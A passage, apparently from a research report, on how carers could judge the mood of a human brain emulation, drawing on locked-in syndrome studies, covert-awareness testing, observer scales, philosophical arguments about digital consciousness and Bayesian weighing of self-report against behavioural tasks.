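*P* = (15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 answers right. An emulation that said yes to every question would score 10, but it would score 15 and pass if carers had used 15 questions whose correct answer was yes.

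Carers should not keep repeating the test until the emulation passes, because a guesser has about a 10% chance of reaching 15 at least once in five attempts. One failure also doesn't prove that the answers are worthless, because an emulation that answers correctly 70% of the time would fail a single test 58% of the time. It is better to decide in advance to ask 60 questions over three sessions and add up the results. A guesser would get 39 or more right only about 1.4% of the time, while the emulation that is right 70% of the time would do so about 84% of the time.

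Some of the questions should use emotional words, such as "Would most people be sad at a funeral?" An emulation that had swapped the meanings of "sad" and "happy" could name objects such as cups correctly and still report the opposite of its mood.

#### Reversed wording and repetition

People who do not understand a question often say yes. To catch this, carers can ask "Is your mood good?" and, several questions later, "Is your mood bad?" Someone who says yes to both is probably agreeing out of habit, although a person with mixed feelings might honestly do so once or twice. An emulation that answered ten such pairs at random would give opposite answers in nine or more of them only about 1% of the time.

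Repeating the mood questions works only together with reversed wording, because an emulation that always says yes will give the same answers every time. Carers should repeat the questions within about an hour, since a different answer the next day might reflect a different mood.

#### Testing insight

An emulation with poor insight could pass all these checks, because telling a cup from a spoon does not require self-awareness. To test insight, carers could show it 20 pictures, ask how many it expects to remember, and then test its recall. Someone with anosognosia for memory loss might predict 18, recall 4 and remain confident in their memory.

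A person can be aware of one problem and not another, so a better check would test awareness of something closely related to mood. Carers could ask whether the emulation enjoys a particular piece of music, then see whether it chooses to play that piece. If it repeatedly claimed to love things it avoided, they should give less weight to its claim to be happy. The table shows the pattern each problem would probably produce.

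| Check | Lost language, good insight | Fluent, poor insight | Says yes to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 known answers | Often fails | Passes | 10 right |
| Reversed mood questions | Inconsistent | Consistent | Yes to both |
| Same questions repeated | Answers vary | Answers agree | Answers agree |
| Predicting its own memory | Good, if it can answer with pictures | Much too high | Cannot be interpreted |

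If an emulation fails with words, carers should try again with pictures before giving up on self-report.

### What people with locked-in syndrome report

Locked-in syndrome shows how misleading it can be to infer someone's mood from their circumstances. The syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many communicate by moving their eyes or blinking.

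In *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patient association, asking them to rate their well-being from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before their stroke. Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or more, and their median rating was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

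The figure of 72% could be much too high. Seventy-seven members did not reply, and Bruno and colleagues left out another 26 because of missing answers. Those 26 had more pain and less education than the people in the analysis. The share of all members who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if everyone outside the analysis was unhappy, to 89%, if they were all happy. Relatives or carers also helped with the answers, so some patients may have wanted to spare their feelings. Many respondents were no longer fully locked in, since 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some limb movement.

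Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that followed 39 patients for six years and found that nearly 75% reported a stable or improved quality of life. This makes adaptation more plausible, but follow-up studies also lose patients who die.

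Only about half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Patients may also keep their suffering from clinical staff. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49% of 51 patients had pain, and most of them said they did not tell staff about it.

The rating scale that Bruno and colleagues used could suit an emulation well, because it does not mention sleep, food or movement. The emulation would compare its present state with the best and worst times it remembered from the original person's life. The original person could rate themselves against the same two memories before the scan. However, people who have lost a great deal may remember their past as better than it was, which would make the present look worse.

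### How well carers judge someone else's mood

Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that relatives and carers tend to assume locked-in patients are less happy than the patients say they are. *Towards clinical application of implantable brain–computer interfaces for people with late-stage ALS* reports that the public, carers and inexperienced doctors may all underestimate the quality of life of people with advanced ALS. Someone who thought that life without a body must be terrible might likewise see misery in a contented emulation.

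*Quality of life and mental health in the locked-in-state* (Aust, Linse and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 almost completely paralysed ALS patients with their partners. The patients answered by looking at parts of a screen, so nobody had to relay their answers. The partners guessed the patients' answers, either in a separate room or a few days later.

The partners' average guess was not clearly wrong, but many individual guesses were. On a detailed measure of quality of life, 8 of 14 partners guessed too low and 6 too high. Patients rated their own lives at 78 out of 100 when their partners guessed too low, and at 45 when their partners guessed too high. This pattern would appear if every partner guessed a middling score. The guesses correlated with the patients' own ratings at 0.43 on this measure and 0.64 on a single question about quality of life.

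That is worrying for carers with one emulation, because the partners were least accurate about patients who were doing unusually well or badly, even though they had known them for years.

Ratings also depend on who the observer is. Rose and colleagues review a study of stroke patients in which a diagnostic interview found depression in 35%. The Signs of Depression Scale flagged 47% when nurses filled it in and 73% when family carers did, although only 30 patients had a carer's rating. The carers missed few depressed patients but also flagged most of the others. If an emulation's sister rated it as depressed and its engineers did not, the sister might have noticed more, or her own grief might have affected her rating.

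### Hidden awareness in unresponsive patients

An emulation might understand what people say to it without answering, as some patients with severe brain injuries do. Doctors test for this by asking an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, then looking for the matching brain activity with a scanner or with EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp.

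The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), covers 353 patients at six centres. It found such activity in 60 of the 241 patients (25%) who showed no visible response to commands. The tests also missed many people, detecting a response in only 43 of the 112 patients (38%) who could visibly follow commands or speak. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a patient who failed a scanner test but said after recovering that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

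EEG tests for covert command-following can also give false positives. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, applied ten published methods to EEG recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven of the methods gave a positive result for no more than 7% of patients, but the other three did for 14% to 23%. With one of those three, the share of patients with at least one positive result rose from 14% after one run to 63% after seven.

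Gorenshtein and colleagues partly fixed the mistakes by correcting one method that had treated overlapping measurements from the same command as independent. Its false alarm rate fell from 23% to 0.8% in new patients, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

Operators of an emulation would have an advantage over these doctors because they could record every simulated neuron directly, but they would still need to know which pattern to look for. Before the scan, technicians could record the original person's brain activity while they imagined tennis and hand movements. The operators could then ask the emulation to imagine the same things and look for similar patterns. They should also run the analysis on periods when nobody has asked it anything, to see how often the method gives a false alarm.

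Following a command shows that an emulation understands language, but doesn't show how it feels. If it could reliably imagine tennis for yes and a hand movement for no, carers could give it the 20 known-answer questions and then ask about its mood. Hawkins notes that patients who communicate this way can usually answer only yes or no, and that they tire easily and lose concentration. Carers should therefore ask the most important questions first.

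A silent emulation may also be trying to answer through a faulty body. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* reports that software can pick up voluntary movements in patients who seem unresponsive. An emulation's operators could check the signals that the brain model sends to its muscles, in case the software that animates the body is discarding them.

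### What observer scales assume

Observer scales rely on a link between feeling and behaviour that an emulation may have lost. A nurse recognises a patient's sadness from the face, voice and hands, which the scales' developers could assume patients had.

| Assumption | Item that depends on it | How it could fail in an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile face | Slow facial movement, sad expression | The animation is stiff, or sad by default |
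| Tears | Weeping spells | The virtual body cannot cry |
| An expressive voice | Sad voice | The speech software gives every sentence the same tone |
| Restlessness that reflects mood | Fidgeting, hand wringing | It has no hands, or a motor fault makes them twitch |
| A choice of things to do | Sitting without doing anything | The operators have given it nothing to do |
| An observer who knew the person | Lack of reaction to pleasant events | The engineers do not know what the person used to enjoy |

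The ten-item stroke questionnaire could badly underestimate or overestimate an emulation's low mood. Six of its items involve tears, eye contact, sleep, aches or fidgeting. An emulation that communicated only by text could not score on any of these, so its maximum would be 12 instead of 30, and it could be very unhappy without reaching the cut-off of 7. A contented emulation with a poor virtual body could score above the cut-off. If its eyes never met the carer's and it had nothing to do all day, it would get 3 points each for avoiding eye contact, sitting idle and not keeping itself occupied, a total of 9.

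If the brain model included the nerves that control the tear glands and facial muscles, operators might be able to recover some of the lost signs by recording when the emulation would have cried or frowned in a working body. Nobody has validated such a measure, and carers would need to know how often the original person cried.

A relative who had known the original person for years would be the best observer, as long as the emulation's behaviour were clear enough to judge. The relative should fill in the chosen scale for the original person several times before the scan, then rate the emulation on the same scale. To reduce the influence of grief or hope, carers could also show undated recordings of the emulation from different weeks, in random order, to someone else who had known the person well.

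## What a human test score shows about an emulation's feelings

Mood tests work in people because low mood changes how they make choices, read faces and answer questions. Nobody can check whether this is also true of emulations by testing a group whose moods are already known, because no such group exists. Carers would instead have to judge whether the tests apply from how closely an emulation's workings match a human brain's.

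### Why the human links might carry over

Suppose a woman in low mood keeps choosing the smaller reward when a tone is ambiguous. Some state of her brain causes those choices, as well as her sighs and her high score on a questionnaire. An emulation that copied all these causes and effects would by definition contain a matching state, so it would choose, sigh and answer as she does. But it doesn't follow that this state would feel bad.

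Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever their parts are made of. A functional organisation consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside signals.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. If the finished silicon brain felt nothing, the person's feelings must have either vanished suddenly or faded gradually. A sudden loss caused by a single chip would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If the feelings faded, someone halfway through would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a twinge. He would be alert and rational but wrong about nearly everything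 he felt, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe.

This reasoning is influential. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists gradual replacement among the experts' reasons for thinking that digital minds are possible. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively states that sufficiently faithful human emulations would be conscious. Early emulations may not be faithful enough.

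### Saad and Bradley's argument

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley make a related argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal digital suffering. People can check that a behaviour goes with a feeling only in their own case, and they know from experience that suffering does not always show. There is also no agreed theory of consciousness to settle the matter.

Instead, they ask whether a series of small changes could turn a normally functioning human into the digital system without altering its functional organisation. Nobody has to carry out the changes, which only need to be physically possible. Each may replace at most a tenth of the system. Applied to mood, the argument runs as follows:

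1. Suppose that such a series connects a contented woman to an emulation, and that the emulation is miserable.
2. Somewhere in the series, two neighbouring systems must then differ noticeably in how they feel.
3. Engineers could fit one of these systems with a switch that swaps the differing part for its neighbour's version.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the subject's mood lurch between better and worse.
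5. The subject would not notice, because every process that could lead to noticing would run exactly as before.
6. It is implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change.
7. The emulation, if it is conscious at all, therefore probably feels much as the woman does.

The conclusion applies only to large differences in mood. Suppose people notice a change in mood only if it reaches 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Replacing the brain a tenth at a time could then change the subject's mood by almost 3 points without the subject noticing any of the ten steps. The argument makes it unlikely that a cheerful woman's faithful emulation is in despair, but it could still be somewhat gloomier than she is.

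### Why a damaged emulation may not qualify

Saad and Bradley define normally functioning humans as conscious, rational adults who have no cognitive impairments or psychiatric disorders and whose minds are not altered by drugs or technology. An emulation with damaged language or memory would not match any such person. Read literally, the definition also excludes a perfect copy of someone with clinical depression.

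The restriction is needed for the sixth step, which requires a subject who would notice a change. Chalmers accepts a similar limit. He does not treat people who deny their own blindness, as in Anton syndrome, as counterexamples to his argument, because they are not fully rational. He writes that "anything goes" in someone whose ability to form beliefs is impaired. An emulation that could not judge its own condition might fail to notice a change in its mood for the same reason.

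Saad and Bradley consider extending their test to people who don't function normally, but only if others can tell how those people feel. So whether a link to an impaired human would help depends on the impairment.

| Emulation | Closest human | Would that human notice a change in mood? | Can others tell how that human feels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a depressed person with good insight | The same person | Yes | Usually, by asking |
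| Damaged language, good insight | Someone with aphasia | Probably | Partly, with pictures or sliders |
| Fluent, poor insight | Someone with anosognosia | Perhaps not | Poorly |
| A fault unlike any known injury | No known patient | Unknown | No |

The extension seems reasonable for the first two. Someone with aphasia who suddenly became miserable would presumably notice, even if they could not say so. The argument fails for an emulation with poor insight, both because the matching patient might not notice the change and because doctors could not be sure how that patient felt to begin with.

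The case in the last row could be the most common. For example, if overly long time steps made an emulation's neurons fire together, a living brain with the same fault might be physically possible, but no doctor would have seen a patient with it.

Carers could also ask for a looser match, for example between whole brain regions rather than single neurons. More emulations would pass, but Saad and Bradley warn that a loose enough standard would connect a human to a laptop. Nobody has worked out how loose the match can be before the argument fails. It would be hard to show that a particular emulation met a strict standard. Matching the original person's test scores would be some evidence, but very different mechanisms can produce the same score.

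### The case that an emulation would feel nothing

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) doubts that copying a brain's wiring would copy its mind. A wiring diagram leaves out hormones and signalling chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine. In the roundworm, such chemicals influence every neuron and synapse, and they can activate or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can make people calm or excited, probably without changing their wiring. A copy of the wiring alone could therefore have the wrong mood or no mood at all.

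Defenders of emulation can reply that the model should include the chemistry. Mandelbaum accepts that this would preserve the idea that function is what matters, but it could require too much detail for emulation to be workable. The objection is strong against emulations built from wiring alone, but weaker against the broader definition used by Zanichelli and colleagues, who treat missing neuromodulation as a gap to fill.

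His other objection would apply no matter how detailed the model was. The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory of consciousness, in which experience depends on the brain's physical mechanisms, including the exchange between electrical and chemical signals. If that theory is right, a computer that only calculated the effects of those signals might act sad without feeling anything.

In one experiment Block cites as evidence, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If the experimenter then picks a row, they can name three or four of its letters, but if asked for all twelve letters, they can still name only three or four. Block concludes that they consciously saw more than they could report, which challenges theories that equate consciousness with being available for report. But the experiment does not show that experience requires living cells. Mandelbaum claims only that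 nobody has ruled out the biological theory.

Mandelbaum also suspects that desire and motivation involve feeling, so an emulation without feelings might do nothing unless someone forced it to. Carers could mistake this for severe anhedonia, since the emulation would ignore every reward. If he is right about motivation, an emulation's eagerness to work for music would be some evidence that it had feelings. That evidence would be much weaker if motivation can exist without feeling.

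#### Replies to the replacement argument

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents gradual replacement as an objection it must answer, in which replacing one neuron makes no difference to consciousness, so replacing all of them makes none either. This resembles the bad argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers's version avoids this mistake because he allows that consciousness might fade and argues that the halfway cases are implausible.

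*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) gives a more careful reply to Chalmers, using the example of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, replacing neurons might likewise make it unclear whether the experience was still there, without ever making it fainter. There would then be no stage at which someone was definitely conscious but badly wrong about their feelings, which is the implausible case Chalmers relies on.

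This reply assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases and that the parts of an experience cannot exist without the whole. Both assumptions are disputed. The reply shows that an unfeeling copy is a coherent possibility, but gives no reason to think it likely. Carers therefore cannot be sure whether even a perfect emulation would feel anything.

### Acting without knowing

Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). He takes the same view of human emulations, telling Live Science that even if people doubt that emulations feel, "it is better to assume they do".

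Under the principle, carers should take a low score as seriously as they would if the original person had produced it, but the principle provides no evidence that the score reflects the emulation's feelings. Precaution can also do harm, since carers who altered a contented emulation's simulated serotonin because of a misleading score might make it worse off. It would be safer to begin with changes that are easy to reverse, such as more visits or different surroundings.

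Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022) gives another reason for caution. He acknowledges Mandelbaum's objections but doesn't try to refute them, and assumes that emulation is likely enough to work that it deserves ethical attention. He describes someone as extremely vulnerable if they need something to flourish and can get it from only one other person, who is free to withhold it. Emulations could be in this position throughout their lives, because whoever controls the computer could change their surroundings, alter their minds or delete them.

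Chomanski considers whether creating such a being is acceptable by imagining a man who can save a frozen embryo only if he also receives a remote control for the future person's moods, intelligence and life. Saving the embryo seems acceptable if everyone can be trusted to act justly, but wrong if people enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on what stops him from misusing the control.

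Chomanski would prefer to protect emulations through competition between protection agencies. Emulations could earn money, pay an agency to protect them, and switch if it served them badly. He admits that this would not work for emulated animals, which could not communicate their choices or sign contracts, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf. A human emulation with severe language damage would need similar help. Its mood scores might then become evidence in a dispute between its makers and its defenders, so it is important to know when those scores can mislead.

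### When the link between mood and score breaks

Even if emulations have feelings, a flaw in an emulation could mean that its behaviour on tests does not reflect them. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. David Chalmers replies that this could not happen if the chips preserved the brain's organisation, because there would be no extra process to produce the patient's horror. A damaged emulation does not have the same organisation as the original brain, so Chalmers's argument does not rule out such a mismatch between its feelings and its behaviour.

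Scanning could easily introduce such flaws. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but not its chemistry, and that different receptor proteins can look the same. Antibody labels can identify only one or two proteins in each slice. If the builders guessed wrong about a receptor, the error could affect the emulation's mood, or only how its mood affects its behaviour.

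The two examples below are invented. Both use the ambiguous-tone task, in which the original person chose the £4 key on 53% of ambiguous tones. Both also use the earlier estimates of the score's spread and reliability.

#### A low score without low mood

Suppose the emulation's mood is the same as the original person's, but a wrongly modelled receptor weakens the signal for large rewards whenever it makes a decision. In the drift diffusion model described earlier, this subtracts 0.41 from the drift rate towards the £4 key. With a boundary separation of 2, the drift rate falls from 0.06 to −0.35, and the share of hopeful responses becomes

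*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.35 × 2)) = 33%

If the person and the emulation each completed four sessions, any drop of more than 17 points would count as reliable, so this 20-point drop would. The control tones would not expose the fault, because they provide much stronger evidence. If the person got 95% of them right, the emulation would get about 94%. Switching which tone paid £4 would not expose it either, since the fault affects whichever tone has the larger reward.

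More sessions would only make the carers more confident in the wrong conclusion, because averaging reduces random error and this error is the same every time. A fault in the dopamine signals could distort scores on the probabilistic reward task in much the same way.

#### A normal score with low mood

Now suppose the emulation has been miserable for weeks. In the original person, low mood would have reduced hopeful responses to 42%, a drop of 11 points, which is the difference Aylward and colleagues found between their groups. But a faulty connection lets only a tenth of that effect reach the emulation's decisions, so it scores 52%.

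With *k* sessions each for the person and the emulation, the smallest reliable change is 34 / √*k* points. If the link were intact, the drop would be large enough to detect reliably after about ten sessions each. With the broken link, the drop is only 1.1 points, and detecting it would take more than 950 sessions each. The carers would see the emulation perform almost exactly like the original person and might take this as proof that it was well.

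#### How much a possible break weakens a result

Carers would not know whether a link was broken, but even a modest chance of it matters. The hospital questionnaire for people with aphasia had a likelihood ratio of about 14, since 56% of patients with a mood disorder and 4% of the others had high scores. Suppose that a broken link would produce a high score half the time, whatever the emulation's mood. If there were a 10% chance of a break, the ratio would be

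(0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 6.4

With a 50% chance, it would be only about 2.

Carers could test whether the emulation's scores track its mood by giving it something that reliably cheered up the original person, such as a call from a close friend, and checking whether its scores changed as the person's had. They would need to have tried this with the person before the scan, over enough sessions to measure the effect. If the emulation's scores did not change, either they do not track its mood or the call had not cheered it up. If they did change, this would suggest that the scores track a brief good mood, though they might still miss a lasting bad one.

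## Combining self-report with the tasks

An emulation might say it is miserable but score normally on every behavioural task, or say it is fine but score badly. Carers should expect such mismatches, because self-report and task scores agree only weakly in biological humans too.

### How closely the two agree in people

Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues (2022) report the largest test of the ambiguous-cue task in *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias*. They ran it online with lines instead of tones and had usable data from 990 people. One line, vertical or horizontal, signalled an imaginary reward of £1, the other signalled £4, and the ambiguous line was diagonal. People with higher scores on the Beck depression inventory tended to give a smaller share of hopeful responses, but the correlation was only −0.13, so depression scores accounted for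 less than 2% of the variation.

Older people and people who did worse on a short reasoning test gave fewer hopeful responses, and age and reasoning ability each mattered about as much as depression. An emulation with damaged reasoning might therefore look gloomy on this task whatever its mood.

Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues also compared the 170 people with the highest depression scores with 197 who scored almost zero. The effect size was 0.3, less than half the 0.73 that Aylward and colleagues found in a much smaller sample.

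Careless answers may explain part of even this weak link. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) point out that most people score low on symptom questionnaires, so anyone who answers carelessly seems to have more symptoms than average. Someone responding at random would average about 31 points on the Beck inventory, which counts as severe depression, and would give 50% hopeful responses in the task, below this sample's average of 58%. Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues removed people who pressed only one key or none, but they acknowledge that the questionnaires needed better checks. If a tenth of the participants had answered everything at random, that alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.06, nearly half the one they found.

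Results for anhedonia are mixed. As described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found no significant link between response bias and self-reported anhedonia. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* screened 1,000 people, excluded those who failed attention checks, and compared 111 people who reported strong anhedonia with 95 who reported very little. The researchers had predicted that the first group would respond less to rewards, but the data were three to six times as probable if the groups did not differ as if they did. By contrast, *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* (2025) reports a link in young people with symptoms of depression.

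In *Anhedonia relates to reduced striatal reward anticipation in depression* (2025), self-reported anhedonia correlated at 0.63 with clinicians' ratings of depression in 131 psychiatric patients. Self-reported anhedonia did not correlate with how often people responded fast enough to win money, but this was a poor test of whether self-report and the task agree, because the computer adjusted the time limit to each person's speed. People with more anhedonia did respond more slowly.

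*Feasibility of smartphone app-based neuropsychological tasks for screening people with subclinical depression* (2026) reports somewhat higher agreement. Among 112 people, several task scores correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.19 to 0.25. Weaker correlations would not have been statistically significant in a sample this small, so these are probably overestimates.

Penninx, Kas and colleagues (2026), in *Research agenda to advance anhedonia assessment, understanding and treatment*, report on a meeting of 24 researchers, industry partners and people with experience of anhedonia. They concluded that anhedonia is not a single thing, and that little is known about how self-report and behavioural measures of it correlate.

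Self-reports and behavioural tasks agree just as weakly in other areas of psychology. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, cite average correlations between 0 and 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, willingness to take risks and creativity. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on risk-taking from more than 579,000 people. Different measures agreed poorly, and self-reports were generally more stable over time than behavioural tasks.

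#### Brain activity may not settle the matter

An emulation's operators could record its simulated neurons, but *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this would show which measure was right. The study combined 40 brain-imaging datasets from 2,175 people who had tried to feel less upset by thinking differently about unpleasant material. It used three measures of how well people could do this: a questionnaire about their habits, their ratings of how they felt during the task, and the drop in activity in the amygdala.

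The questionnaire correlated at 0.05 with the ratings and 0.01 with the amygdala response, and the ratings and the amygdala response correlated at 0.08, but two questionnaires on the same subject correlated at 0.67. The study concerned control over emotions rather than mood, and brain scanners are much cruder than a recording of every neuron. Even so, operators would need evidence that a pattern of activity tracked mood before they used it to overrule what an emulation said.

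### Why the agreement is so weak

#### Unreliable tasks

Dang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the way psychologists design tasks. Reliability depends on how much people differ from one another, compared with the noise in their scores:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Experimenters like tasks that affect nearly everyone in the same way. For example, almost everybody is slower to name a word's ink colour when the word spells a different colour. Such tasks give dependable results, but people differ so little on them that noise can hide the differences.

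Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task × reliability of questionnaire)

The reliabilities given earlier were 0.48 for the ambiguous-cue task in the study by Pike and colleagues and 0.84 for the PHQ-9. At those values, even a perfect link between the two measures would appear as a correlation of only 0.63. But noise cannot explain most of the disagreement, because correcting for it only strengthens the −0.13 correlation from Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues to −0.20. That correction may be too large, since scores from different halves of their single session agreed very well (0.92).

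#### Different time spans

A task measures a few minutes of behaviour, while a questionnaire may cover weeks. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* (2026) gives this as one reason questionnaires on impulsiveness and apathy did not predict how fast healthy young adults responded to signals or stopped themselves from responding.

If time span were the main problem, task scores should agree better with self-reports collected repeatedly, at about the same times as the tasks. In *Within-subject reliability, occasion specificity, and validity of fluctuations of the Stroop* (2024), people repeatedly did short tests of self-control in daily life and reported on themselves. When researchers compared each person's better and worse moments, the few significant correlations between tasks and self-reports were 0.06 to 0.10 in size. Collecting both at about the same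 time did not help much here, though mood might behave differently.

#### Different things measured

Dang and colleagues also argue that tasks tend to show the best that people can do, while questionnaires show what they usually do. They give the example of people with manipulative or callous personalities, who do as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as much less empathetic. Such people seem able to understand others' feelings but not inclined to.

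Low mood may produce a similar split. In *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* (2026), people with anhedonia performed as well as a comparison group on a task in which they worked for rewards, but they liked the task less as it got harder and rated their own performance as worse. An emulation might likewise do everything its testers asked without enjoying any of it. It might also respond quickly whenever a signal appeared but never start anything on its own.

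When the task and the questionnaire disagree, carers could run more sessions to reduce noise, but this would not help if the two measure different things, in which case they could both be right. The correlation between them is still small after correcting for noise, which suggests that they often do measure different things.

### How far each result should move an estimate

Carers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a result should change their minds. The approach in the rest of this section is inferred from human data. It isn't established practice, and nobody has tried it on an emulation.

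The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose carers start with a 20% chance that an emulation is depressed, which is odds of 0.25. They give it a questionnaire that correctly classifies 85% of depressed people and 85% of others. These figures are illustrative, although the PHQ-9 does about this well under the most favourable conditions. If the questionnaire works equally well on emulations, a high score is 5.7 times as likely from a depressed emulation as from one that isn't depressed (0.85 / 0.15). Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 1.42, or a probability of 59%.

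A blunted reward bias changes the estimated chance of depression much less. The results from Cheng and colleagues imply an effect size of about 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is halfway between the two groups' averages, 54.6% of depressed people fall below it, compared with 45.4% of healthy people. A score below the cut-off then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which raises the estimated chance of depression from 20% to 23%.

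| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | 20% |
| High questionnaire score | 5.7 | 59% |
| Low questionnaire score | 0.18 | 4% |
| One blunted reward bias | 1.2 | 23% |
| Three independent task results of that strength | 1.7 | 30% |
| High questionnaire score, but three normal task results | 3.3 | 45% |

It would take ten independent task results of this strength to match one high questionnaire score. Even a reward bias two standard deviations below the healthy average has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, which would raise the chance of depression to 28%.

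### When one flaw spoils several tests

Multiplying the three task ratios is valid only if the results are independent, meaning that among emulations in the same mood, those with a bad score on one task are no more likely than the rest to have a bad score on another. A single flaw in an emulation could easily make the results dependent. Weak dopamine signals might reduce both the reward bias and hopeful responses to ambiguous tones, and blurred vision might spoil every test that uses pictures.

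Suppose there is a 20% chance that the emulation has a flaw that would produce low scores on all three tasks whatever its mood. Without the flaw, all three scores would be low in 16.3% of depressed emulations and 9.4% of others. The likelihood ratio for three low scores is then

(0.8 × 0.163 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.094 + 0.2) ≈ 1.2

Three low scores would therefore give carers no more evidence about mood than one did before, but they would raise the chance that the emulation has the flaw from 20% to about 70%. When several tasks suggest low mood, carers should check for a shared fault before treating the agreement as confirmation.

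Questionnaires and tasks can also share a fault. An emulation that answered at random would look depressed on both, because it would average 13.5 on the PHQ-9, above the usual cut-off of 10, and would give fewer hopeful responses than most people do. Carers should therefore run the reliability checks described earlier before comparing its answers with anything else.

Response habits can also create false agreement between measures. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) argue in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* that people who lean towards the positive or negative end of symptom scales may do the same when rating their confidence in a task. An emulation that habitually chooses the negative end might look unhappy on a questionnaire, on a mood slider and when rating other people's faces.

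Carers can reduce the problem by choosing tests that have little in common. An ambiguous-tone task, a picture scale and a rating by a relative are less likely to share a fault than three picture tasks answered with the same two keys.

### Measuring change from the emulation's own baseline

The group differences are small partly because healthy people vary. Comparing the emulation with the original person's baseline removes that variation. If the person and the emulation each complete four sessions of the reward task, the difference between their averages has a typical error of 0.45 standard deviations, based on the earlier formulas.

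Suppose depression lowers everyone's bias by 0.23 standard deviations. With the cut-off again set halfway, the likelihood ratio for a low score rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the chance of depression given a low score rises from 23% to 27%.

Carers could learn much more from a large drop. A drop of 0.89 standard deviations would count as reliable under the earlier rule, and measurement error alone would produce one that large only 2.5% of the time. If depression lowered everyone's bias by the same small amount, about 7% of depressed emulations would show such a drop, and seeing one would raise the chance that the emulation is depressed from 20% to 42%.

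But the group average might hide large differences between people. The average would be the same if four in five depressed people had a normal bias and the fifth person's bias fell by 1.15 standard deviations. A reliable drop would then raise the chance of depression to 62%, slightly more than a high questionnaire score does. Nobody has shown which pattern is closer to the truth.

Both calculations assume that the emulation has no relevant fault. This is a serious weakness, because any copying fault would also show up as a change from the original person. Comparing the emulation with its own earlier weeks would help. If its reward bias fell in the third month while its software and its scores on the control tasks stayed the same, a copying fault would be an unlikely cause. Carers need both comparisons, because the second would miss an emulation that had been miserable since its first day.

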